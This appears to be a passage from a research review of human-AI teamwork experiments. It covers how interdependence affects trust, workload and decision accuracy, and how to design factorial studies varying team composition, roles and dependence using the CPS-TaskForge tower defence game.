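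The researchers take this as a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone. But the metric may have missed something, because a partner who stays out of the way or takes over another part of the job could seem cooperative without receiving any onions. Comparing average ratings with average counts can't settle this. A better test would check whether the same person gives higher ratings after rounds with more constructive handovers.

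People's sense of dependence also changes with how the AI behaves. In *Is it me or is it us* (Müller, Graf and colleagues, 2025), 94 people rated agents with no, partial or high autonomy. They perceived more task interdependence with a partially autonomous agent than with one that had no autonomy, but no more with a highly autonomous one. Studies that compare different AIs therefore shouldn't assume that perceived dependence stays constant when the task does.

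*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) offers two newer questionnaires. In one, people rate how cooperative a partner was during a single interaction. In the other, they report whether working together felt like being a team. In three studies with 409 people in total, covering a card game, a language model and a decision-support system, the questionnaires distinguished between more and less cooperative partners. They also have versions for human partners, which would help compare mixed and all-human teams. But they measure how good the cooperation felt and not whether the members needed to cooperate.

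### Mapping dependence in advance

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) treats dependence as a design problem. Its interdependence analysis is a table that designers fill in before the team starts work. They break the job into small parts and use colours to mark, for each part, whether one member can do it alone and how another member could help. A simplified version for the tower game might look like this.

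| Part of the job | Offence player alone | Help from a support player | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing offence towers | Can do it (green) | None possible (red) | None |
| Destroying slow enemies | Can do it (green) | Slowing them makes it quicker (green) | Optional |
| Spotting an undefended path | Sometimes misses one (yellow) | A warning makes it more reliable (yellow) | Optional |
| Destroying fast enemies | Can do only part of it (orange) | Slowing them is essential (orange) | Required |

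Johnson and colleagues call required dependence "hard" and optional dependence "soft". Soft dependence includes warnings and progress reports, so the table can record help that a count of handovers leaves out. The table also shows which parts of a job create the dependence, whereas the labels "required" and "optional" usually describe a whole task.

They used the method in a 2013 virtual robotics competition, in which an operator remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The operator could easily recognise a hose that the robot couldn't, but could do little to help the robot balance because of a half-second delay. Either could position the robot's hand to grasp the hose, but neither was fully reliable, so the designers supported both options.

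The team first tried to automate the grasp with a recorded sequence of actions. This failed repeatedly, partly because the operator could no longer check the grip. The designers then let the operator pause, change or repeat each step. In the competition's five hose runs, 8 of 50 such sequences failed, and the team recovered every time. This illustrates why optional help can matter. The team also won the competition. All the teams controlled the same simulated robot, but each had its own software and operators, so the win doesn't show how much the analysis contributed.

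The table lists possible forms of help, but team members may not use them. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) therefore adds two questions about each member: whether they are willing to take the role and whether circumstances allow it. For example, a person may be happy to carry a heavy object with a robot but prefer to carry a light one alone. The researchers evaluated the extended table through interviews and a focus group, with nine participants in total, but did not test whether it predicts what teams do. Researchers could test this by filling in the table before a game and comparing it with a record of who helped whom.

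## What changes when teammates need each other more?

When a task makes a person and an AI depend on each other more, the work usually takes longer, and the person's trust in the AI may change more sharply when it makes mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from scripted agents in simulated rescue missions and from a preprogrammed robot arm. Newer experiments use language models on problems where each member knows only part of the answer, but few of them vary how much the members need each other.

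### Four versions of one rescue mission

*The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* (Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. Each of 80 people worked with an agent called RescueBot to find eight injured victims in a simulated disaster area and carry them to a drop zone within ten minutes. Stones, trees and boulders blocked many entrances. RescueBot followed fixed rules. It went to the closest unsearched area, reported what it found and waited for the person to decide what to do.

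Twenty people played each of four versions, which differed in what the two members could do alone.

| Version | Clearing obstacles and rescuing victims |
|---|---|
| Complete independence | Either member could do everything alone |
| Complementary independence | Only RescueBot could clear obstacles, and only the person could rescue victims |
| Optional interdependence | Either member could act alone, but acting together was four times faster |
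| Required interdependence | The two had to do everything together |

The members also needed each other in the second version, despite the word "independence" in its name. The person couldn't get past an obstacle alone, and RescueBot couldn't rescue anyone. By the formal test described earlier, the mission required cooperation unless every victim was in an open area. The four versions therefore don't form a simple scale from low to high dependence. The last two differ from the first two by including joint action, where both members work together on the same obstacle or victim.

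The researchers also made RescueBot give wrong advice once, to see how trust breaks and recovers. Heavy rain hit the area three times, and anyone caught outside lost ten points and couldn't move until it stopped. RescueBot's first warning was right. Before the second storm, it forecast light rain and advised the person to keep working, and afterwards it apologised and explained the error. Its third warning was right. After each storm, people rated their trust in RescueBot from 1 to 5.

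| Version | After first correct advice | After wrong advice | After second correct advice | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | −0.22 |
| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | −0.23 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | −0.66 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | −0.41 |

Trust fell in every version after the wrong advice and then partly recovered. In the two versions with joint action, the last trust rating was still reliably lower than the first. In the other two, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

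Verhagen and colleagues correctly conclude that trust failed to return to its original level only in teams with joint action. However, final trust ratings were similar in all four versions, and highest in the version that required joint work. The teams with joint action had started with somewhat higher trust, so a similar final rating left them further below their starting level. Trust did not differ significantly between versions at any single point.

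The result is also clearer for optional joint action than for required joint action. The overall drop in trust was 0.44 points larger when joint action was optional than when teammates were completely independent (rough 95% interval 0.12 to 0.76, calculated from the published test statistics). When joint action was required, the drop was 0.19 points larger than under complete independence (interval −0.12 to 0.50), so having to work together may do no more lasting damage to trust than working separately.

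### Trust and the agent's track record

The researchers also compared people's trust with RescueBot's record, which was 100% correct after the first forecast, 50% after the second and 67% after the third. The correlation was 0.42 under complete independence and 0.40 under complementary independence, but 0.60 when joint action was optional and 0.69 when it was required. They see this as a sign that joint action makes trust better calibrated, meaning closer to the agent's actual reliability.

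This is largely the same finding in another form. RescueBot's record took only three values, so the correlation mostly reflects how sharply trust fell and rose. People in the joint-action versions lowered their ratings by about 1.1 points after the wrong advice, compared with about 0.6 points in the other versions, and larger changes tend to produce a higher correlation. It is also unclear what rating a 50% record deserves, so the larger change may have been an overreaction.

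People's decisions changed less than their ratings. The researchers counted a decision as appropriate if someone followed correct advice or ignored wrong advice. By the end, the average share of appropriate decisions was between 58% and 62% in every version. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect because each person made only three decisions. Ignoring the wrong forecast was also partly luck, because people had no earlier mistake to warn them.

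The versions also differed in how fast the team could work. In the optional version, clearing a boulder took 12 seconds alone and three seconds together. People may have rated RescueBot more highly because it had just saved them time, whether or not they felt dependent on it. The main outcomes were trust and reliance, and the published results don't compare completion times or scores, so they can't separate the two explanations.

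### Waiting for a teammate

A smaller study on the same rescue mission, Kim's (2023) bachelor's thesis *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams*, did measure speed. It compared 15 people in teams where both members could do everything (complete independence) with 15 in teams where members had separate jobs (complementary independence). Teams with separate jobs took longer on average, 586 seconds instead of 494, and rescued fewer of the victims, 83% instead of 98%. Kim suggests that their members often had to wait for each other, sometimes while a partner crossed the whole map. Trust hardly differed between the two conditions.

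Waiting also seems to explain the results of an experiment with a real robot arm. In *Task Interdependence in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zhao, Henrichs and Mutlu had 31 students build three toy houses from magnetic blocks with a robot that followed preprogrammed movements. They compared pooled, sequential and reciprocal dependence, three of the patterns introduced at the start.

| Pattern | How the work was split | Average time (seconds) | Task load | Described the robot as a machine or tool |
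|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | The person built two houses and the robot built one | 99 | 2.27 | 8 of 11 people |
| Sequential | The two took turns placing blocks | 258 | 2.00 | 4 of 10 people |
| Reciprocal | The robot built the bases, and the person built and attached the roofs | 131 | 1.72 | Nobody |

In Zhao and colleagues' study, the pooled pattern was faster than the reciprocal pattern, which they treat as the most interdependent and had expected to be the fastest. The sequential pattern, in which teammates take turns, was by far the slowest. In interviews, people in the sequential group said they spent most of their time watching the robot and waiting for it to finish. People in the reciprocal group could work ahead at their own pace.

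The robot also did more of the work when the two took turns, placing about half of all the blocks, compared with building one of the three houses in the pooled version. Since it always moved at the same slow speed, this would have lengthened the job even without extra waiting. A faster robot might have changed the ranking.

The paper's abstract also reports that people in the reciprocal group felt less stress, but the evidence for this is weak. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to fall under stress, but it didn't differ reliably between any two groups. People in the reciprocal group rated their task load lower than people in the pooled group did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

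People's view of the robot changed much more clearly. In the pooled group, some people barely noticed it and two felt they were competing with it, while everyone in the reciprocal group felt they were working with it toward a shared goal. But greater dependence didn't steadily improve people's view of the robot, since they rated it least lifelike in the sequential group, where a mistake by either member could ruin the whole house. Needing a partner may feel like teamwork only when people also have some freedom over their own part.

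### Harder work and more messages

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) reports an earlier rescue experiment that measured a wider range of outcomes. In it, 72 people each completed two missions with a scripted RescueBot. In the low-interdependence mission, the person and RescueBot each had their own drop zone and four victims to deliver. In the high-interdependence mission, they had to bring all eight victims to one drop zone in a set order. RescueBot also lost the ability to carry critically injured adults and to tell boys from girls, so it had to ask the person for help.

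People reported a higher workload in the high-interdependence mission (39.4 out of 100) than in the low-interdependence mission (34.5). Teams also performed worse on a score that combined speed, the number of victims rescued and whether they arrived in the right order. Based on a calculation from the published ranks, a random score from the low-interdependence mission would be better than a random score from the high-interdependence mission about 71% of the time.

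Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the extra coordination made the mission more demanding. That is plausible, but RescueBot's lost abilities would have made it harder too. Those lost abilities may also explain why people trusted RescueBot less in this mission, whereas trust started no lower in the 2024 version with required joint action. In 2022, only RescueBot needed help because of its own limits, while in 2024 neither member could do anything alone. People may mind depending on a capable partner much less than working with one that keeps asking for help.

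The 2022 experiment also measured reliance, defined as the share of victims that the person found first but RescueBot rescued. Reliance fell when interdependence was high, but the design made a drop almost inevitable because RescueBot could no longer carry some of the victims.

The results on communication are more informative. All four versions of RescueBot asked for help when they needed it. Three also reported what they were doing, in some cases with reasons, while the fourth was otherwise silent. People sent more messages in the high-interdependence mission if RescueBot reported on its work, but not if it was silent. Answering requests for help can't fully explain this, because the silent version made them too.

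Twice during each mission, the researchers paused the game and asked eight questions about RescueBot, such as where it was and which areas it had searched. People answered more questions correctly when interdependence was high. With the silent version, for example, correct answers rose from 18% to 56%. But three of the eight questions differed between the two missions. Two of the new ones were about which victims RescueBot couldn't carry or identify. These facts don't change, so they are probably easier to remember than the location of a moving robot, and some of the improvement may come from easier questions.

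### Sharing a limited resource

Teammates can also depend on each other because they share resources, such as the budget in the tower game. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, a 2023 study by Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, varied how much influence an AI teammate had over a team's shared resources. People's own performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew over time, while a decrease in its influence could encourage them to do better. A highly influential AI also made the work feel more mentally demanding.

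This may be because people try harder when a teammate leaves more for them to do. A simpler explanation is that people with fewer resources have less chance to score, however hard they try. These results are also for individual performance, so a team could still do better overall by giving most of its resources to a strong AI, even if its human members stopped improving.

In the qualitative results, people cared more about whether an AI used the resources to help them reach their own goals than about how much influence it had. They didn't necessarily object to an AI with a lot of influence. This suggests that how an AI uses its control may affect acceptance more than how much control it has.

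### When each member has part of the answer

In rescue and assembly tasks, members depend mostly on each other's actions, whereas in a hidden-profile task they depend on each other's information. All members share some facts, and each also has facts that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a poor option, and the best one becomes clear only when members combine what they know.

Suppose three players in the tower game have to choose between two layouts, and the layout with more advantages is the better one.

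| Who knows about them | Advantages of layout A | Advantages of layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 | 1 |
| Player 1 only | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Player 3 only | 0 | 1 |
| What each player sees | 3 | 2 |
| What the team knows | 3 | 4 |

Every player starts out preferring A. If only two share their private facts, the layouts tie with three known advantages each. The team can identify B as the better layout only if all three players share theirs. Like the two identical trucks described earlier, the players need each other even though they don't have functional roles.

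Human teams often fail at these tasks. A 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. This is good evidence that human teams are less accurate when members depend on each other's information.

### AI members that hold some of the facts

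An AI teammate could help by remembering and repeating facts that people overlook, or it could become one more member whose facts the team ignores. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested this with 215 people in 81 teams. Some teams had only human members, with the facts divided among them. The others also had a member based on ChatGPT. In some mixed teams the AI had centralised knowledge, and in others it had asymmetric knowledge, as the people did.

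Human-AI teams made more accurate decisions than human teams when the AI had centralised knowledge, but not when its knowledge was asymmetric. When it was asymmetric, teams were also more likely to mistrust the AI and to focus on criticising its contributions.

The successful version may be weak evidence about how teams pool information, because with knowledge centralised in the AI, people needed the AI more and each other's facts less. That makes the task closer to taking advice from an expert. Adding an AI that was more like an ordinary member, with incomplete knowledge, brought no clear benefit, though a benefit is still possible. If the teams were evenly divided, there were 27 of each kind, and the margin of error on a difference between two accuracy rates near 50% would be about 27 percentage points.

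The leadership study by Weidmann and colleagues, discussed earlier, also used hidden profiles. Each of 249 people led six groups of three human followers and six groups of three AI followers based on GPT-4o. In each group, half of every member's clues were private and followers could talk only to the leader, so leaders had to draw out clues from AI followers just as they did from human ones.

Averaged over human and AI groups, a leader one standard deviation above the mean solved 53% of the problems, while a leader one standard deviation below it solved 10%. Leaders' results with AI followers correlated strongly with their results with human followers (0.81 after correction for measurement error). The analysis compares leaders, so it doesn't show whether AI followers were better or worse than people at passing on what they knew.

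### AI members that help people share

An AI can also support a team without knowing anything about the options. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 three-person groups to choose the best of three job candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes. Everyone could see four of them, and each member privately knew two more. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

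Two thirds of the groups had a facilitator based on GPT-5, which could read the discussion but not the ratings. After each message, the model scored three possible responses for helpfulness: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member or arguing for another candidate. If the best one scored above 70 out of 100, the facilitator sent it, either to one member privately or to the whole group.

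| Facilitator | Groups where all three chose correctly | Private facts shared about the best candidate (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| Messages to individual members | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

Facilitation raised the success rate by 24 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 41 points. Better sharing probably doesn't fully explain this gain. Private messages helped as much as group messages, yet they didn't reliably increase the number of private facts that members shared. Even the groups that shared the most revealed fewer than half of the relevant private facts.

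Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. The gain may therefore have come from AI helping people choose better, helping them agree on one candidate, or both. The task was also easier than a typical hidden profile because each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so one member started with the right one.

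Other experiments have had less success. According to Córdova and colleagues, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) found that an AI facilitator could increase the amount of information people shared but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate. In a master's thesis, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) put three people and an AI agent in a group chat. Depending on the condition, the agent asked questions to draw out information, brought together what people had said, did both, or stayed out of the discussion. Groups were most accurate when the agent stayed out.

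In Hsu's study, an agent that only asked questions got people to reveal more private facts, but it also increased their mental load and made decisions worse. An agent that only brought information together improved the experience but didn't prompt enough sharing. Combining the two offset some of these drawbacks. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator also combined several kinds of help, and it spoke only when the model judged it useful, which may partly explain why it did better.

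Sharing increased somewhat in all three experiments, but accuracy clearly improved in only one. Getting people to reveal facts is not enough, because the team also has to notice which option those facts support.

### Outcomes that researchers have hardly tested

Experiments that made a person and a machine more dependent on each other have produced changes in time, workload, communication and people's views of their partner. The evidence on time and team performance is the most consistent, but it comes from tasks with built-in waiting or a less capable partner. The evidence on trust is less settled, and nobody has shown that greater dependence changes how often people follow an AI's advice.

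Researchers have hardly tested whether dependence helps or hurts a mixed team's ability to find a solution. In the rescue and assembly tasks, people knew from the start what they had to do, so the results mainly show how well they did it. Hidden-profile tasks require a team to work out the answer, but most mixed-team experiments that used them changed what the AI did and kept the division of facts the same. Zercher and colleagues changed what the AI knew, but this affected both who needed whom and how much the team initially knew about the options.

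The evidence lacks a comparison between mixed teams that have to pool their facts and otherwise identical mixed teams in which every member has all the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) included both conditions, but its groups were either all AI agents or all people (24 groups of four).

The experiments that varied dependence on a partner's actions also used only pairs. A person in a pair has to get any help from the AI, but two people teamed with an AI could turn to each other and leave it out, even on a task meant to make all three work together. Counting constructive handovers, the useful exchanges described earlier, could show whether this happens, but none of these experiments did so.

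## How can researchers vary one factor while holding the others still?

To separate the effects of composition, roles and dependence, researchers need a task in which each factor has its own setting, and must randomly assign teams to combinations of those settings. This is difficult because changing one factor often changes another. None of the experiments described so far varied all three separately.

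### A generator of team tasks

This report's tower defence examples come from CPS-TaskForge, software by Haduong and colleagues that lets researchers create many versions of the same game. Researchers can choose which towers each player can build, whether players share a budget, how enemies behave, and whether players communicate by text or voice. The software records purchases, messages and scores.

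It comes with a checklist of ten design questions adapted from the PISA framework. Three of them are about the team.

| Question | Example values |
|---|---|
| What fraction of teammates are human or AI? | HHH, HA, HAA or HHA |
| How symmetrical are the roles? | Two players have the same support towers, and the third has all the offence towers |
| How do teammates depend on each other? | The team can't win the level without support towers |

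The other seven cover how the task measures success, how long one attempt takes, how skill develops with repetition, how many solutions work, who has which information, how much stress players are under, and how they communicate.

The checklist has separate questions for roles and dependence, but its examples show that the two are closely linked. The player with the offence towers can't build the support towers the team needs, so that player needs a teammate.

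### A case study with human teams

Haduong and colleagues tried out the game only with people, so their results provide no evidence about AI teammates. They recruited 42 people in 12 teams of three or four. They used the first four teams to adjust the difficulty and excluded another because a member left early, which left seven teams in the final data. *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* (Haduong, 2025) lists 31 people in those seven teams, which must be a mistake, since seven teams of up to four have at most 28 members.

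Each team played three levels three times. Players had different sets of two to four towers and could communicate only by text chat. An earlier version of the paper by Haduong and colleagues gives the win rates for the final round of each level. All seven teams won level 1, five (71%) won level 2, and the same number won level 3. With so few teams, the true win rate on the harder levels could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

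The game got people to collaborate. About 29% of the classified messages were about planning or negotiating a strategy, and teams won the same level with quite different layouts. But the study wasn't designed to test any of the three factors. Every player was human, players always had different towers, and the researchers didn't compare teams of three with teams of four. The levels also became harder as teams gained practice, so we can't use the win rates to separate the effects of difficulty and experience.

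Two teams seemed confused about the goal, which was to win while spending as little as possible. They often spent more in later rounds even after winning an earlier one. Such confusion could mislead researchers studying mixed teams, because an AI that understood the scoring could raise its team's score without being better at teamwork.

The game engine has plug-ins that could add AI players, but Haduong and colleagues didn't test any. Researchers who want to use CPS-TaskForge with mixed teams will first need an AI that can play the game and discuss it.

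### How the factors get entangled

Adding a player changes either the team's resources or how much its members need each other. Suppose three players each have 400 gold, for a total of 1,200. Giving a fourth player 400 would raise the total to 1,600, and the larger team might do better just because it has more money. Keeping the total at 1,200 would leave each player with only 300. If the cheapest winning layout costs 350, each player could win alone in the team of three but would need help in the team of four.

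A new member can also bring information. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) presents software in which a person and an AI agent share a workspace. In an experiment with 99 people, users preferred what they produced with a GPT-4o agent to what an agent produced alone in 86% of travel-planning sessions, 74% of data-analysis sessions and 66% of sessions writing about related research. But the solo agent received only the initial request, while the collaborating agent could also ask the person what they wanted. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra information, and a written list of the person's preferences might have helped the solo agent just as much.

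Roles and dependence are easier to separate, but the game needs a source of dependence other than the division of towers. One option is a switch on each tower, and the following design varies how many players must press it.

| Dependence | Everyone has the same towers | Players have different towers |
|---|---|---|
| No joint action | One player switches on a tower, and further presses do nothing | The same rule |
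| Optional | One player is enough, but a second press makes the tower fire faster | The same rule |
| Required | A tower works only after two players press its switch | The same rule |

The right-hand column works only if each player's towers can win alone when one press is enough. Otherwise, the different towers would create required dependence in all three rows. Researchers can check this by having one person play the level with each set of towers. Under "no joint action," teammates can still help each other by giving advice.

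CPS-TaskForge has no setting for the switch, so researchers would have to program it. A simpler alternative is to vary whether players share a budget. Suppose three players have identical towers and the cheapest winning layout costs 1,000 gold. If they share 1,200 gold, any one of them could build the whole layout. If they have 400 each, all three must contribute. The towers, enemies and total gold stay the same. However, a shared budget creates a different kind of dependence, because one player can waste everyone's gold.

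A team's composition can undermine a carefully designed rule. If a tower needs two players, the AIs in an HAA team could switch on every tower and leave the human with nothing to do, while the humans in an HHA team could ignore the AI. Requiring all three players would prevent this. Joint action would also be much easier with an AI that responds instantly than with a human who is busy elsewhere on the map, so researchers may need to slow the AI down.

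When players have different towers, researchers also have to decide which set the AI gets. If it always gets the most powerful set, they can't separate the effect of adding an AI from the effect of giving it an important job. With 30 HHA teams and three sets of towers, the AI could have each set in 10 teams.

Researchers should check that players noticed the intended difference. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes two rating scales that could help. One covers how work passes between members, and the other covers how much each task requires teamwork. Tasks designed to be more interdependent scored higher on both scales, but the scales were only moderately correlated, so using both makes sense.

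### A full design with 24 cells

An experiment could combine the six versions of the game in the table with four compositions: HHH, HHA, HAA and AAA. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 cells, each with its own combination of composition, roles and dependence. With 30 teams per cell, the experiment would need 720 teams.

Each composition appears in six cells, so it has 180 teams. The study would therefore need 180 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 0) = 1,080 people. Paying each person $20 an hour for an hour and a half, as in the case study, would cost $32,400.

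This is a large experiment, but each cell is still small. Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, with a two-sided test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two groups of *n* teams each, the smallest difference they can detect this reliably is approximately:

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

Here *d* is measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. With 30 teams in each group, *d* is 2.80 × 0.258, or about 0.72.

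| Comparison | Teams in each group | Smallest difference detectable (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| One cell with another | 30 | 0.72 |
| One composition with another | 180 | 0.30 |
| One dependence level with another | 240 | 0.26 |
| Same towers with different towers | 360 | 0.21 |

If team scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, two single cells would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be detected, while the two role levels would have to differ by only about 3. Comparing two cells would often miss a difference as large as the average gain over humans alone in Vaccaro and colleagues' latest meta-analysis (0.53 standard deviations, or about 8 points here).

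The comparison of roles is much more sensitive because it uses all 720 teams. Half have the same towers and half have different ones, and both halves contain the same mix of compositions and dependence levels. The main effect of roles is the difference between the two halves' averages.

Opposite effects can cancel out in a main effect, though. If different towers raised scores by 10 points when dependence was optional, lowered them by 10 when it was required and made no difference otherwise, the main effect would be zero. Researchers therefore also need to test for interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. This takes more data. To test whether the effect of roles differs between HHH and HHA teams, they would compare four groups of 90 teams and could reliably detect a difference between the two effects only if it were at least about 0.59 standard deviations.

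Researchers should choose their main comparisons in advance instead of searching all the cells for interesting differences. The cells form 276 possible pairs, so even if no factor had any effect, about 14 pairs would probably look different at the 5% level.

### Why the team is the unit of analysis

The calculations use the number of teams, not the number of people, because teammates influence one another. If one member finds a winning layout, all three get the same high score, so those three scores aren't independent evidence.

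Suppose a researcher compares two groups of three-person, all-human teams but enters each team's score once for every member. The data set looks three times as large as it is, so the standard error is too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 26% of the time.

Teammates can differ in ratings such as trust, so each person's answer adds some information. But people who have shared a good or bad discussion are likely to give similar ratings, and the analysis must account for this. Repeated games raise the same problem, because games played by the same team are not independent. The 63 games in the CPS-TaskForge case study came from only seven teams.

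If all the AAA teams use the same model, 180 teams are 180 runs of one AI system, which can show how reliably that system performs but not how other models would perform. Researchers should use the same model version and settings throughout, and run all the conditions over the same period. If they tested HHH teams in March and HAA teams in June, any change in the model or the recruits could look like an effect of composition.

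Dropouts can also bias the comparison. If each person has a 5% chance of leaving early, about 14% of HHH teams would lose at least one member, compared with about 10% of HHA teams and 5% of HAA teams. HHH teams also take longer to form, because three people must be available at once, and the most impatient people may leave before the task starts. To reduce this problem, researchers could have everyone wait in the same online lobby until enough people arrive, then randomly assign them to teams.

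### What smaller designs give up

A researcher who can't recruit 1,080 people has several options, all assuming 30 teams in each group.

| Design | Teams | People | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 cells | 720 | 1,080 | – |
| No AAA teams | 540 | 1,080 | The AI-only baseline |
| Half the cells, spread evenly across the compositions | 360 | 540 | The ability to separate some main effects from interactions |
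| One dependence level | 240 | 360 | Any evidence about dependence |
| Each team plays all three dependence levels | 240 | 360 | Independence between games, and precision about composition and roles |

Dropping the AAA teams saves computing costs but doesn't reduce the number of people needed. It also removes the baseline for judging whether the humans added anything, so the saving is usually not worth it.

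Having each team play all three dependence levels is more attractive because researchers can compare each team with itself, which removes much of the variation in ability. But teams may carry habits from one version to the next, as Jundt and colleagues' review suggests, so researchers should vary the order. This design would also have only 60 teams per composition instead of 180, which would raise the smallest detectable difference between two compositions from 0.30 to as much as 0.51 standard deviations. Averaging each team's three games would reduce this somewhat.

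The drawback of running half the cells is harder to see. For example, a simpler experiment with two compositions, two role levels and two dependence levels has eight possible cells, and the researcher runs these four.

| Composition | Towers | Dependence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHA | Same | Optional | 60 |
| HHH | Different | Optional | 60 |
| HHH | Same | Required | 60 |
| HHA | Different | Required | 70 |

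These four cells can't show whether the AI raises scores, even though each level of each factor appears twice. HHA teams average 65 and HHH teams average 60, which could mean that the AI adds five points. But the averages would be the same if the AI made no difference and any team scored 70 when players had different towers and had to work together. An HHH team would then also have scored 70 in that version of the game, but the researcher never ran that cell.

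Another common approach is to start from one reference cell and change one factor at a time. This would take seven cells: the reference, three other compositions, one other role level and two other dependence levels. Dividing the same 720 teams among them would put about 103 in each, enough to detect differences of about 0.39 standard deviations. The full design can detect a main effect of roles about half that size because every team contributes to the comparison. It can also test for interactions.

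### Scripted partners

Even when a study includes the right experimental conditions, human teammates vary widely in skill and mood. PISA avoided this by using scripted computer partners. Shaw and Child (2017) examined the benefits and drawbacks of this approach in *Utilising technology in the assessment of collaboration*. A simulated partner might go off topic or suggest a misleading strategy, and the student typically chose one of four replies. Students could therefore face comparable disagreements and problems, which made it easier to compare their scores.

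This made the conversation much less natural. Students couldn't contribute their own ideas, only recognise good ones among the options. They may also have picked the reply that seemed likely to score well instead of what they would really have said. Shaw and Child also question whether students and computer partners were socially interdependent, because the outcome didn't matter to the computer.

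A script lets researchers precisely control the AI teammate's role and what it knows, but it becomes unmanageable when people can respond freely. Four replies at each of ten steps produce more than a million possible conversations, so researchers have to keep steering people back to the same few points. Scripts are therefore better suited to narrow questions, such as how people react when a teammate makes a particular mistake, than to studies of problems where the team has to discover its own solution.

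### Simulated people

A language model can play a human teammate without a fixed script. Shao and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate users of their AI agents. For each task, they gave it information that the agents didn't have, so the simulated users had something to contribute, unlike most of those in Kotalwar and colleagues' experiment.

Shao and colleagues also compared sessions with simulated and real users. The same types of error tended to be common in both (the rankings had a correlation of 0.80), but the rates differed. Communication problems occurred in 80% of simulated sessions and 65% of real ones, while failures to recognise the limits of the available tools and resources occurred in 13% of simulated sessions and 28% of real ones.

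Simulated users also finished the task less often than real people. Paired with a GPT-4o agent, they produced a result in 74% of travel-planning sessions, 97% of sessions on related research and 89% of data-analysis sessions. Real people working with the same kind of agent always produced one, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the users' active efforts to complete the task. The real sessions also used live tools such as Google Maps instead of stored data, so the users weren't the only difference.

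Simulated people are therefore useful for rehearsing an experiment. Researchers could run all 24 cells cheaply to find unclear instructions or levels that are too easy. But simulations can't measure the effect of replacing a human with an AI, because an HHA team with two simulated humans is an AAA team whose members have different instructions.

### Hiding or disclosing the AI

Researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants which teammates are AIs. Telling them matches how people usually work with AI and requires no deception, but any difference between HHH and HHA teams could then come from the AI's behaviour, from people's attitudes to a teammate labelled as an AI, or from both.

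Labeling a partner as a computer can by itself change how people communicate. Shaw and Child cite a study in which people who were told their partner was a computer made fewer references to emotion and to their bond with the partner, even when the partner was human.

Hiding the AI, as Yan and colleagues did, keeps participants' expectations more similar across team compositions. But it may require deception, which researchers should justify to an ethics board and explain to participants afterwards. Researchers may also have to slow down the AI's replies, add spelling mistakes or stop it from doing work that would give it away, so the experiment would no longer test the AI as people normally use it.

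As a compromise, researchers can tell all participants, before assigning them to teams, that any teammate may be a person or an AI. This is true, and the instructions are the same in every condition. Participants will still guess which teammates are AIs, so researchers should ask about those guesses at the end.

To measure the effect of the label itself, researchers need four groups, with human and AI teammates each described either correctly or as the other kind. Adding this to the full design would double the 18 cells that include people and require another 540 teams and 1,080 people. A separate experiment with a single version of the task would be much more practical.

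| Type of teammate | What researchers control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted computer partner | What it says and when | People can't respond freely |
| Language model playing a person | Its instructions and knowledge | It may not behave like a real person |
| AI presented as human | Expectations about the teammate | Deception, and limits on what the AI can do |
| AI identified as AI | What people know about the teammate | The effects of its behaviour and its label are mixed |
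| Possible AI, not identified | The instructions in every cell | People make different guesses |

### Other adjustable environments

CPS-TaskForge isn't the only environment that researchers could adapt. Two alternatives cover some of the same factors but have different strengths.

| Environment | Composition | Roles | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS-TaskForge | Built for one to four or more players, but AI players need extra software | Which towers each player can build | Enemies, towers, and shared or separate budgets |
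| Collaborative Gym | One person and one AI agent in the published experiments | Which actions each member can take | Private or shared information |
| MATRX | A list of human and AI members | Each member's actions and speed | How far members can see, plus any joint actions that researchers program |

Collaborative Gym is the best suited of the three to office-style work, such as analysing data or writing a document. The software identifies who takes each action and can show information to one member or to everyone, so a researcher could keep both members' actions the same and vary only who sees which facts, as in a hidden-profile task. But its published experiments used pairs, so they don't directly show how to compare HHA with HAA.

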